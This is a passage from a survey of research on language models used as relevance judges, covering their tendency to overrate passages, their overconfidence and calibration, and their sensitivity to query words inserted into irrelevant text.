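| Llama | 19% | 6% | +0.12 | 51% | 8% | +0.69 |
| Mistral | 22% | 4% | +0.18 | 55% | 7% | +0.65 |
| Qwen | 23% | 3% | +0.21 | 45% | 7% | +0.52 |

Every model overrated passages more often than it underrated them, on both scales and in both years. Gemma's grades for DL 2019 were slightly higher on average than random grades. Llama had the smallest mean bias on the yes-or-no scale in 2019, partly because its many wrong rejections offset some of its overrating. Its kappa with the assessors was 0.30, compared with 0.42 for Qwen, whose mean bias was nearly twice as large.

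Most errors on the four-grade scale were mild. The models often gave a 1 or a 2 to a passage that the assessor had graded 0, but rarely a 3. When Yu and colleagues converted the four grades to yes or no by the TREC rule, the overrate ratio was lower than when they asked for a yes or no directly. A model that has to choose between yes and no may accept a passage for being on the right subject, whereas with four grades it can give that passage a 1. If so, anyone who needs yes-or-no labels may do better to ask for four grades and convert them.

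The same models also compared passages in pairs, where overrating would mean failing to prefer the better passage. Between 24% and 45% of the comparisons ended in a tie because the model's choice flipped when the passages changed places. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of comparisons were ties. The models consistently preferred the worse passage much less often, in 4% to 10% of comparisons, and when a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Yu and colleagues count the ties as overrating of the worse passage. This is a broad use of the term, since a model that undervalues the better passage or favours whichever comes first would also produce ties.

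All four models are very small by the standards of 2026, so these percentages say little about how far the best current judges overrate.

### Larger models

The leaning towards high grades persists in larger models, but it is weaker. Agichtein and colleagues report these mean biases for two of Anthropic's models, each grading one passage at a time:

| | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 | DL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
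| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.34 | +0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.17 | +0.25 | +0.34 | not reported |

Both models graded too high even though their prompts stated the usual share of each grade. The bias might have been larger without that information.

Sonnet's overrating was mostly mild as well. In each of the four collections, it gave a 2 or 3 to only 4–9% of the passages that assessors had graded 0. Although it was too lenient on average, it also severely underrated some of the best passages. It gave 24% of the top-graded passages in DL 2019 a 0, and 17% of those in DL 2020. It almost never did this in DL 2021, where its mean bias was highest.

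More reasoning does not reliably make a judge stricter. Benescu and de Jong had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grade the DL 2019 passages with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Its average grade was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, so the mean bias rose from +0.24 to +0.44. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, compared five models on DL 2020 and found no clear advantage for larger models or for those that reason. They suggest that judging relevance may be mostly a matter of setting the threshold correctly.

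The wording of the prompt can shift that threshold considerably. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) gave models passages from DL 2021 and 2022. Assessors had accepted 33% of these passages as relevant. GPT-4 accepted 31% when the prompt asked for a grade and an explanation, but 57% when it asked how useful the passage would be for writing a report.

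### A collection where some models look strict

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested three models on whole Wikipedia articles from INEX, a series of retrieval evaluations. The INEX assessors had highlighted every relevant part of each article in the 2009 and 2010 collections, and an article counts as relevant if any part of it is highlighted. The models were given the query with its description and narrative, and labelled each article relevant or not.

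Saha and colleagues used all the relevant articles but only a sample of the non-relevant ones, which they took from three parts of a ranking that merged the submitted runs. The table shows the share of articles that each model labelled correctly, for 2009 and then 2010.

| | Relevant | Non-relevant, ranks 1–100 | Non-relevant, ranks 400–500 | Non-relevant, ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 94% | 30%, 30% | 42%, 40% | 48%, 46% |
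| GPT-4.1-mini | 61%, 72% | 78%, 80% | 86%, 86% | 88%, 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57%, 64% | 81%, 83% | 87%, 88% | 90%, 90% |

Llama accepted about 70% of the high-ranked non-relevant articles and more than half of those far down the ranking. The two OpenAI models accepted far fewer non-relevant articles but rejected between 28% and 43% of the relevant ones. Saha and colleagues call both models excessively conservative.

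The length of the articles may explain part of this. One highlighted paragraph is enough to make an article relevant, and a model that considers the article as a whole may miss that paragraph. When Saha and colleagues asked models to extract the relevant text, the models did worse on long articles that contained little of it.

A model that rejects many relevant articles can still accept too many overall. If GPT-4.1-mini judged a pool of 30 relevant and 70 non-relevant articles at its 2009 error rates for relevant articles and for non-relevant ones in the top 100, it would wrongly reject about 12 and wrongly accept about 16. It would therefore accept about 34 articles, compared with the assessors' 30.

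### Errors by the assessors

Overrating is defined against the assessor's grade, which may be too low. Benescu and de Jong examined the 94 passages that GPT-5.1 with reasoning graded 3 and the assessor graded 0, and concluded that the assessor was wrong in 89 cases. For the query "difference between a mcdouble and a double cheeseburger", for instance, the assessor gave a 0 to a passage explaining that one has a single slice of cheese and the other has two. The assessor also gave a 0 to a correct definition of a declaratory judgment when the query asked for that definition.

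Some of the 89 are more doubtful. For the query "example of monotonic function", the passage mentions a proportion that grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. Benescu and de Jong made these decisions themselves, and they recommend that trained annotators compare the human and model grades.

Even if they are right about all 89, these cases explain little of the overrating. The 94 passages are about 1% of the collection, so raising each by three grades adds only 0.03 to the average, out of a total bias of 0.44. Most of the rest comes from smaller increases, such as from 0 to 1, which they did not check in the same way.

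### What overrating does to nDCG

nDCG divides a system's score by the score of the best possible ordering. Higher grades can raise both, so they do not necessarily raise nDCG. If a judge doubled every grade, no system's nDCG would change. But the scale stops at 3, so a lenient judge gives good and very good passages the same top grade, and a system no longer gets a higher nDCG for ranking the very good ones first.

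Suppose a topic has four judged passages, with grades 3, 3, 2 and 1. System P returns the first three in that order, and System Q returns the first, third and fourth. A lenient judge raises every grade below 3 by one.

| | Assessor's grades | nDCG@3 | Lenient judge's grades | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 3, 3, 2 | 1.00 | 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 |
| System Q | 3, 2, 1 | 0.81 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.92 |

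The gap between the systems falls from 0.19 to 0.08, even though the judge graded both in the same way. If Q had returned the first three passages in a worse order, the lenient judge's grades would have shown no difference. Overrating affects comparisons between good systems most, because these systems return mainly passages near the top of the scale. A weak system that returns irrelevant passages is still easy to identify, unless the judge raises those grades too.

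Agichtein and colleagues also observed inflated scores with a small model that they trained on 16 human labels per topic. Its mean bias was +0.22 on DL 2021 and +0.58 on DL 2022, and its grades raised the nDCG@10 of every run, by an average of 0.14 and 0.20. An nDCG@10 of 0.80 based on such a judge's grades is therefore not comparable with 0.80 based on assessors' grades. The model also ranked the runs less accurately than the team's grading programs, which had the same labels and a mean bias below 0.1. Its tau was 0.85 in 2021 and 0.87 in 2022, compared with 0.93 in both years for the programs.

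Low bias does not guarantee a good ranking of the best systems. On DL 2022, the programs written without labels for the topic had a mean bias of only +0.13, but they ordered the ten best runs less accurately than the heavily biased classifier.

Researchers also can't detect overrating from nDCG alone. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, all but one of the 46 retrieval runs scored lower with the models' grades than with the assessors', and the best run fell from 0.693 to 0.676 over the top 30 results. The models may have been stricter, since their prompt told them to ignore passing mentions of a subtopic, but the scores would also fall if the models had given more high grades to passages that the runs ranked low or missed.

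### Why "not relevant" is often the safer label

A lenient judge tends to accept documents, so its rejections are more likely to be right than its acceptances. Alaofi and colleagues report results for five of the stronger models of 2024, each with three prompts. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the model accepted a larger share of passages than the assessors did. Its "not relevant" labels were right 82% to 98% of the time, and its "relevant" labels only 39% to 69%.

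A newer model showed the same asymmetry in a related task. *PrionNER* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to select abstracts for a dataset of biomedical texts about prion diseases, and checked 1,383 of its decisions by hand. The model had wrongly accepted 113 abstracts and missed only 17 relevant ones. Its "related" label was right 87% of the time and its "unrelated" label 97%.

Leniency only partly explains why "relevant" labels are less reliable than "not relevant" ones. In the study by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4o with the simplest prompt labelled 32% of the passages relevant, almost the same share as the assessors did, yet its "not relevant" labels were right 84% of the time and its "relevant" labels 69%. When most documents are irrelevant, a "not relevant" label is more likely to be right to begin with. The gap should therefore shrink, and could reverse, in a pool where most documents are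 relevant.

A judge whose "not relevant" labels are usually right can still miss many relevant documents. GPT-4o rejected 68 of every 100 passages, and 16% of those rejections were wrong. It therefore missed about 11 passages, a third of the 33 that the assessors had accepted. Command-R+, a model from Cohere, missed almost none with the same prompt, but only because it accepted 84 of every 100 passages, most of them wrongly.

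## Overconfidence: high certainty in wrong judgments

A wrong judgment does less harm when it comes with low confidence, because someone then knows to check it. Most language models tested as relevance judges are overconfident, so their confidence gives little help in finding errors. Some report nearly as much confidence in their wrong labels as in their right ones. People are also overconfident about some documents, but no published study seems to have compared their confidence with models' on the same relevance judgments.

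### Calibration error

Confidence calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the labels a well-calibrated judge gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, as are about 60% of those at 0.6.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the judgments into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of judgments that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its share of all *n* judgments:

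ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*(*b*) / *n*) × |accuracy(*b*) − confidence(*b*)|

Suppose a relevance judge labels 1,000 passages with an average confidence of 0.97, and 750 of the labels are right.

| Confidence | Judgments | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.89 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.99 | 620 | 0.775 | 0.215 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 0.97 | 750 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

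The ECE is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.215 = 0.22. This equals the overall gap between confidence and accuracy because confidence is too high in both bins. If it were too low in some bins and too high in others, the ECE would be larger than the overall gap. For example, a judge might give half its labels with a confidence of 0.6 and get 80% of them right, and give the other half with a confidence of 0.9 and get 70% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but its ECE is 0.2.

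A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help to find errors. If a judge gave all 1,000 labels in the table a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could tell which 250 labels were wrong. A judge that gave every right label 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97 would be badly overconfident, yet its confidence would separate right from wrong perfectly. Rescaling can correct the second judge's overconfidence, but it cannot help to find the first judge's errors, because all of that judge's labels have the same confidence.

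AUC can measure how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. Used this way, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about errors and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same judgment.

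One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probability of the label token. If a model gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.96 and the other three grades a combined 0.04, its confidence in the 2 is 0.96. This is the probability that the model will print a 2 in response to that exact prompt, which may differ from the chance that an assessor would also give a 2.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number, such as a score from 0 to 100. The model generates this number like any other text, and it may depend more on the scores the model usually gives than on the case being judged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found this pattern in a different task, in which models recommended items and rated their confidence. Average confidence was between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue. Claude averaged 73 and Mistral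 85, and each stayed close to its own average whatever the catalogue. A model whose stated confidence barely changes looks overconfident on hard material and underconfident on easy material.

Researchers can also measure consistency by running the judgment several times and counting how often the label stays the same. The runs have to differ, for instance in prompt wording or passage order, because repeating an identical prompt with the randomness setting at zero reveals little. For a passage on the border between grades 1 and 2, a model might print a 2 with a probability of 0.97 under one wording and a 1 with a probability of 0.95 under another. Its token confidence is high both times, but its consistency is only 50%.

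*Trust or Escalate* (2024) estimated the confidence of models that judge which of two answers people would prefer by varying the sample preferences shown to the model. It gave the model samples from several annotators, one at a time, and combined the resulting judgments into a confidence estimate. This halved the expected calibration error (ECE) compared with token probabilities and stated confidence.

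Training particularly affects token probabilities. A language model first learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, which rewards accurate probabilities. If one word follows a phrase 70% of the time, the best prediction gives it a probability of 0.7. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This stage rewards the preferred answer but doesn't directly reward realistic probabilities for the alternatives, so probability can become concentrated on a single answer. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), such training may harm the calibration of output probabilities.

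When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it has usually stated its conclusion by the time it prints a grade, so the grade's token probability may be close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have reached a different conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns the model's chance of solving the problem at all, from confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether this particular answer is right.

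### Token confidence in right and wrong labels

Yu and colleagues examined the token probabilities of the four small open models whose overrating they had measured. The table shows each model's average confidence in its grades for TREC DL 2019. Grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, whether the model or the assessor gave them.

| | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
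|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.977 |
| Llama | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| Mistral | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| Qwen | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

Gemma's confidence was slightly higher when it wrongly accepted a passage than when it correctly accepted one. The other models' confidence was 0.001 to 0.021 lower for wrong acceptances. The results for DL 2020 are similar. The largest difference there was Llama's, with confidence of 0.908 for correct acceptances and 0.870 for wrong ones.

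The table may slightly understate how well confidence tracks errors, because its "right" columns include some wrong grades. If the assessor gave a passage a 0 and the model gave it a 1, this rule counts the model as right to reject the passage, even though its grade was too high. But Yu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked for a plain yes or no, which avoids this problem. Every model's average confidence was above 0.95 for both right and wrong labels.

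The yes-or-no results also show roughly how large the overconfidence was. The models' error rates imply that 54% to 75% of their labels were right, depending on the model and year. Their average confidence therefore exceeded their accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more in every case, and by over 40 points for Gemma on DL 2020. ECE is always at least as large as this overall gap.

Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence does not usefully indicate whether a judgment is reliable. Their averages make this plausible for these models but don't prove it. When probabilities are this close to 1, the averages for right and wrong labels could differ very little even if right labels tended to get higher probabilities. Yu and colleagues did not report AUC or accuracy at different levels of confidence, which would help test this.

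A model's token probabilities can be informative even when its labels are poor. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an older model, Google's FLAN-UL2, grade 5,000 query-document pairs from TREC-COVID, and it gave 4,793 of them the lowest grade. Ranking the documents by these grades, with ties left in BM25 order, produced an nDCG@10 of about 0.65. Ranking them by the probabilities the model assigned to each grade, which distinguished among documents with the same label, produced 0.77.

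### Confident choices that contradict each other

Pairwise judging exposes overconfidence without relying on human labels. Yu and colleagues found that in about three quarters of the pairs where a model's choice flipped with the order of the passages, its confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders.

If one passage is more relevant than the other, exactly one of the model's two contradictory choices is correct, so its accuracy over the two orders is 50%. Its confidence was therefore at least 45 points too high in these cases, whichever passage the assessor preferred.

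Even when a model chose the same passage in both orders, its confidence barely indicated whether the choice was right. On DL 2019, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 for right choices and 0.963 for wrong ones, and Llama's was 0.981 and 0.978. Consistency was a much better indicator. Choices that stayed the same when the order changed were usually right, whereas only half of those that flipped were. Asking the model twice, once in each order, would tell a user more than the token probability, although it doubles the computation and doesn't catch errors that the model makes in both orders.

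### Confidence that the model states

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, measured the stated confidence of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The models graded passages from DL 2019, DL 2020 and LLMJudge, a dataset made for testing relevance judges. After each grade, the researchers used a further request to show the model its grade and ask how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the grade was correct.

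Chen and colleagues tested each model under eleven conditions. One used the ordinary prompt, and the other ten added a description of a personality high or low in one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The low-conscientiousness prompt, for instance, described someone who dislikes strict schedules and often leaves tasks until the last minute. They wanted to know whether imitating these traits would change a model's calibration, because psychologists have linked some of them to over- and underconfidence in people.

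They scored the results with three measures devised by Tetsuya Sakai, one of the paper's authors. With confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the measures are:

R_O = 1 − average confidence in wrong judgments

R_U = average confidence in right judgments

HMR = 2 × R_O × R_U / (R_O + R_U)

A higher R_O means less overconfidence, and a higher R_U means less underconfidence. HMR, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are fairly high. In Chen and colleagues' example, a judge gets three documents right, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.3. R_O is 1 − 0.575 = 0.425, R_U is 0.633 and HMR is 0.508.

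With the ordinary prompt, the four larger models were very confident even when wrong. On DL 2019, GPT-4o's average confidence was 96 for right grades and 89 for wrong ones. Low conscientiousness improved both R_O and HMR in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and grading prompt, and high neuroticism improved them for most models. High conscientiousness tended to raise confidence in right grades but also to increase overconfidence in wrong ones.

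### Better knowledge of errors or a different scale

R_O or HMR can improve without the model getting better at recognising its errors. A model that always gave its confidence as 50 would get an HMR of 0.5, far above GPT-4o's 0.20 on DL 2019, although its confidence would contain no information. The difference between average confidence in right and wrong grades is more informative, and can be calculated from the published scores as R_O + R_U − 1. The table gives the results for DL 2019 on the 0–100 scale, with the simpler of the two grading prompts.

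| | Ordinary prompt: right | Wrong | Difference | Low conscientiousness: right | Wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 89.1 | +6.9 | 93.6 | 83.7 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 81.5 | +10.7 | 87.8 | 72.3 | +15.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.2 | 80.2 | +12.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 | +15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.3 | 85.8 | +6.5 | 91.3 | 84.1 | +7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.5 | 58.2 | −6.7 | 50.2 | 44.4 | +5.8 |

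The difference grew for every model here, and in 21 of the 24 combinations overall. This could reflect better recognition of errors or just a stretched confidence scale. Under the low-conscientiousness prompt, GPT-4o's average doubt (100 minus its confidence) rose from 4.0 to 6.4 for right grades and from 10.9 to 16.3 for wrong ones. Multiplying every doubt by roughly 1.5 would produce nearly the same averages without changing which judgments had more confidence than others. The figures for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 fit a similar explanation. AUC would help distinguish the two explanations because a change of scale does not affect it, but Chen and colleagues did not report it.

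Llama-3-8B is an exception. With the ordinary prompt, it was more confident in its wrong grades than in its right ones, possibly because the small model reported relevance instead of confidence, giving low confidence scores to irrelevant passages even when it had graded them correctly. A low-conscientiousness prompt reversed this pattern on DL 2019.

In one case, HMR improved even though the model was more confident in its wrong grades than in its right ones. On LLMJudge, the high-neuroticism prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's average confidence to 56 for wrong grades and 38 for right ones. Its HMR still rose from 0.38 to 0.41, because the drop in confidence for wrong grades outweighed the drop for right ones.

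Evidence from other tasks also suggests that personality prompts mostly shift models' stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models to answer questions as an expert, a layperson or people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence changed in stereotyped ways, but their accuracy stayed the same.

Stated confidence can still be somewhat useful as input to a trained classifier. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the eleven grades and eleven confidence figures that a model had produced for each passage of DL 2021 as input to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on human labels for 10% of the passages, or about 430, and repeated this with 50 random training samples. The table gives the classifier's average kappa with the assessors on the remaining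 passages, again for the simpler grading prompt.

| | Best single personality | Grades only | Grades and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.376 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.113 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

Adding confidence raised kappa for all three models, so the confidence figures contain information that the grades lack. The models' confidence may still have been poorly calibrated, and higher confidence may not even have gone with fewer errors, because the classifier could use any regular pattern, such as a tendency to state low confidence for a certain kind of irrelevant passage. The comparison with the best single personality is uneven because the classifier learned from 430 human labels and the personality prompts did not. The method also takes 22 requests to the model per passage, eleven for grades and eleven for confidence figures,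 while ordinary judging takes one.

### Probabilities from 2026 models

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. No published study seems to have measured the calibration of current frontier models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, as relevance judges. The nearest evidence comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who tested what they call decision models. These models take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each without generating text. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, promising calibrated probabilities.

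Zhuang and colleagues gave Jev the official TREC DL grade definitions and added its probabilities for grades 2 and 3 to get the probability that a passage was relevant. Of the DL 2021 passages to which Jev gave a probability above 90%, assessors had labeled only 66% as relevant. The other models they tested, including two open decision models and three conventional ranking models, were not well calibrated either.

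The error they found is closer to overrating relevance than to overconfidence. A model's confidence in a label differs from the probability of relevance it gives, since a probability of 0.1 means 90% confidence that a passage is not relevant. For the three models whose results they plot, passages were relevant less often than predicted across the probability scale. A model with this error is too confident when it accepts passages but not confident enough when it rejects them. For example, if fewer than 30% of the passages given a probability of 0.3 are relevant, the model's 70% confidence in rejecting them is too low.

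Much of this error came from the scale of the probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues used human labels from 2019 to fit a simple correction that changed the probabilities but not the order of the passages. The correction also removed much of the error in the 2021 results. With it, Jev predicted relevance better than FLAN-UL2 and the conventional ranking models, mainly because it better distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

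For models that reason before answering, the evidence is indirect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, logic, reading and other questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. The researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. The average expected calibration error (ECE) on this test was 0.04 for reasoning models and 0.15 for the others.

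Another of their tests is more like relevance judging. The models saw a question with an answer, which was false about half the time, and stated how likely the answer was to be correct. They tended to be overconfident, trusting the supplied answers too much, which resembles the leniency of relevance judges. The good calibration of reasoning models on life expectancy may therefore not carry over to relevance, where the correct answer depends on an assessor's reading of the query.

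### Comparing models with human assessors

Studies of overconfidence in relevance judges typically treat the assessor's label as correct and count any different label from the model as an error, so they measure how well the model's confidence predicts agreement with one person. They don't show whether the model is more overconfident than that person, because the TREC DL judgments don't record how sure the assessors were.

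Treating one person's label as the truth can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. Some of its confident "errors" may be the assessor's mistakes, like those Benescu and de Jong reported. On other documents, informed people disagree. If half of all assessors would label a document relevant, a judge that predicts a single assessor's label should have a confidence of about 0.5, however well it understands the document.

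A few studies have recorded people's confidence in their relevance judgments. The most detailed is Al Harbi's *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors* (2016). He had 48 university students judge news articles for four TREC topics, including attacks by black bears and the causes of railway accidents. Each student judged 36 articles as relevant or not relevant and stated how certain they were of each judgment. Al Harbi counted a judgment as right if it matched the NIST assessor's. He chose some articles on which earlier judges largely agreed and others on which they were divided.

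The students used four versions of the form, 12 students to each. The table shows the results for the two simplest versions.

| | Agreed articles: share of judgments | Right | Disputed articles: share of judgments | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two choices** | | | | |
| Definitely | 78% | 90% | 72% | 58% |
| Guessing | 22% | 70% | 28% | 58% |
| **Three choices** | | | | |
| Definitely | 76% | 95% | 55% | 53% |
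| Maybe | 23% | 67% | 37% | 47% |
| Guessing | 1% | 67% | 8% | 67% |

On disputed articles, the students were clearly overconfident. They chose "definitely" for most of their judgments, but these were right only slightly more than half the time. In the two-choice version, their "definite" judgments were no more accurate than their guesses. The 67% accuracy for guesses in the three-choice version is unreliable because it is based on only about a dozen judgments.

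On articles where people generally agreed, the students' certainty was a useful guide to their accuracy. With two choices, 90% of their "definite" judgments were right, compared with 70% of their guesses. For both kinds of article together, the figures come to about 80% and 65%. Their certainty was therefore some indication of their errors overall, but it failed on the articles where a warning would have been most useful.

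The two experiments are too different to show that people's certainty is a better guide to their errors than models' confidence is, even though the small models tested by Yu and colleagues were almost equally confident in right and wrong labels. The experiments used different documents, and the students chose words to express their certainty, while the models' confidence was measured in probabilities. Al Harbi reported accuracy at each level of certainty, whereas Yu and colleagues reported average confidence for right and wrong labels. The students were also not trained assessors, and the topics were not their own.

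The evidence on trained assessors concerns their confidence about whole topics. *The relative effects of knowledge, interest and confidence in assessing relevance*, a TREC study published in 2007, found that assessors' confidence affected how many documents they marked as relevant and how many of those they marked as highly relevant. Confidence and leniency may therefore be hard to separate in people too.

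People are typically overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In research on tasks other than judging relevance, Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, while Xu and colleagues found that their three models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. A judge whose confidence barely changes with difficulty will be most overconfident on the hardest cases.

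In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a language model judged the same items, choosing which of two stories was more similar to a third and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. The model rated its confidence 5 in 69 cases, most of the total, and agreed with the human annotators in 93% of them. Among these cases, agreement was 97% where the annotators had also given a 5, but only 67% where their confidence was lowest. The annotators' ratings could therefore be used to tell easy cases from hard ones, while the model had given them all the top rating. The sample is small, and similarity between stories is not relevance, but the same design would work for search if several assessors and a model judged the same documents and rated their confidence on the same scale.

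## What in the document the model responds to

A relevance judge that grades too high may be responding to the query's own words in the documents it wrongly accepts. A passage that answers a query usually repeats some of those words, so a judge that only checked for them would still agree with assessors fairly often. Its agreement on an ordinary test collection would therefore not reveal that it was only matching words.

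Experiments that separate whether a passage answers the query from whether it contains the query's words show that language models respond to both. They recognise an answer that shares no words with the query, but many also give a passage a higher grade when it contains the query's words but no answer. The models tested date from 2023 to 2025. Matching words affected the stronger ones less, so the effect is probably smaller in current frontier models.

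### An answer without the query's words

Researchers can test whether a judge responds to meaning or to words by changing one and holding the other fixed. Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessor and the model had labelled non-relevant, added one sentence to the beginning of each and had the model grade them again. The table shows the three kinds of sentence for the query "do goldfish grow". The last column applies the official TREC DL definitions.

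| Added sentence | Has the query's words | Answers the query | Reasonable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." | No | Yes | 2 |
| A remark that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Yes | No | 0, perhaps 1 |
| "do goldfish grow" | Yes | No | 0, perhaps 1 |

A judge that responded only to meaning would raise the grade for the first sentence and change it little for the other two, while one that responded only to words would do the reverse.

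When the added sentence answered the query, most of the four small open models gave a grade of 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to recognise relevance when the sentence doesn't share words with the query. But a 2 is the right grade for an answer surrounded by unrelated material, so only the 1s look like errors. The odd wording may explain some of the 1s, since a reader has to know that goldfish are cyprinids.

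The models differed more when the sentence contained the query's words but no answer. Gemma graded these passages about as highly as those with a real answer, while Qwen left most of them at 0. Adding the query itself had the largest effect. Gemma then gave most of the irrelevant passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen changed their grades comparatively little. Gemma had also overrated ordinary passages the most.

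These results probably show the effect near its maximum, because Yu and colleagues put the sentence where earlier research had found it influences models most. Few real passages open with the exact query.

### The query's words in irrelevant text

Alaofi and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test in 2024, on nine models with three prompts each. For each of the 53 queries in DL 2021, they made a nonsense passage of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, then inserted the query at a random point. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a 3. It made fewer such errors with the two longer prompts, and also when the query's words were scattered through the passage. GPT-4o, a newer model, made far fewer of these errors.

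They also inserted queries into real passages that both the assessor and the model had rejected. GPT-4 wrongly raised the grade more often than it had with nonsense, but usually only to a 1.

Judges that agreed more with assessors, as measured by kappa, generally made smaller errors on these tests. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and average error was −0.68. But the simplest prompt did badly on the tests despite its good agreement with assessors.

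A follow-up by Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026), *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, looked for the same weakness in unaltered passages. The passages GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected. The gap was between 5 and 11 percentage points, and statistically significant, for each of the nine models. The wrongly accepted passages even contained slightly more of the query's words than the rightly accepted ones.

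This pattern alone does not prove that the words caused the errors. A passage that contains more of the query's words is also likely to be closer to the query's subject, and so legitimately harder to reject. The insertion tests are stronger evidence because they leave the rest of the passage unchanged.

If judges favour the query's words, they should also favour search systems that work by matching words. Alaofi and colleagues rescored the 163 runs of DL 2021 and 2022 and found that the models' grades raised the scores of traditional systems, which use no neural networks, by nearly twice as much as they raised the scores of neural systems. But much of this difference arose because the traditional systems were weaker and so returned more irrelevant passages for a lenient judge to accept.

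To allow for this, the researchers compared the 13 traditional runs of DL 2021 with five neural runs that had the same average nDCG@10, 0.45. The difference shrank but remained for every model except GPT-4o, which raised the neural runs more. The researchers acknowledge that five runs are too few to settle the matter. A statistical analysis of all the runs separated the effect of a system's type from that of its quality. Type mattered for most judges, and it mattered most for GPT-4o. This analysis measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so GPT-4o's judgments may well favor neural systems.

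These judges can't be relying mainly on matching words. Agichtein and colleagues' BM25 judge, which only matches words, had a tau of −0.56 on DL 2019, while the nine language models had taus between 0.78 and 0.94 on the 2021 and 2022 runs. Each language model's grades were used to compare 6,903 pairs of runs. Six models' grades never made a run significantly better when the assessors' grades made it significantly worse, and the other three models' grades did so in only nine cases in total.

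### A weaker link on Wikipedia articles

Unlike Alaofi and colleagues, Saha and colleagues infer that the model's wrong acceptances have no strong link to the query's words. They used the INEX collections of Wikipedia articles and took the non-relevant articles in the top 100 of each merged ranking. They then compared each article's BM25 score for the query with the probability of relevance that Llama-3.1-8B gave it. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the 2009 collection and 0.28 for 2010, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

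The two results conflict less than they seem to. Search systems had ranked all of these articles highly, so most of them probably contained the query's words. A feature that varies little within a group tends to correlate only weakly with other variables, even if it has a large effect. Llama also accepted about 70% of the articles, which left few rejections to explain.

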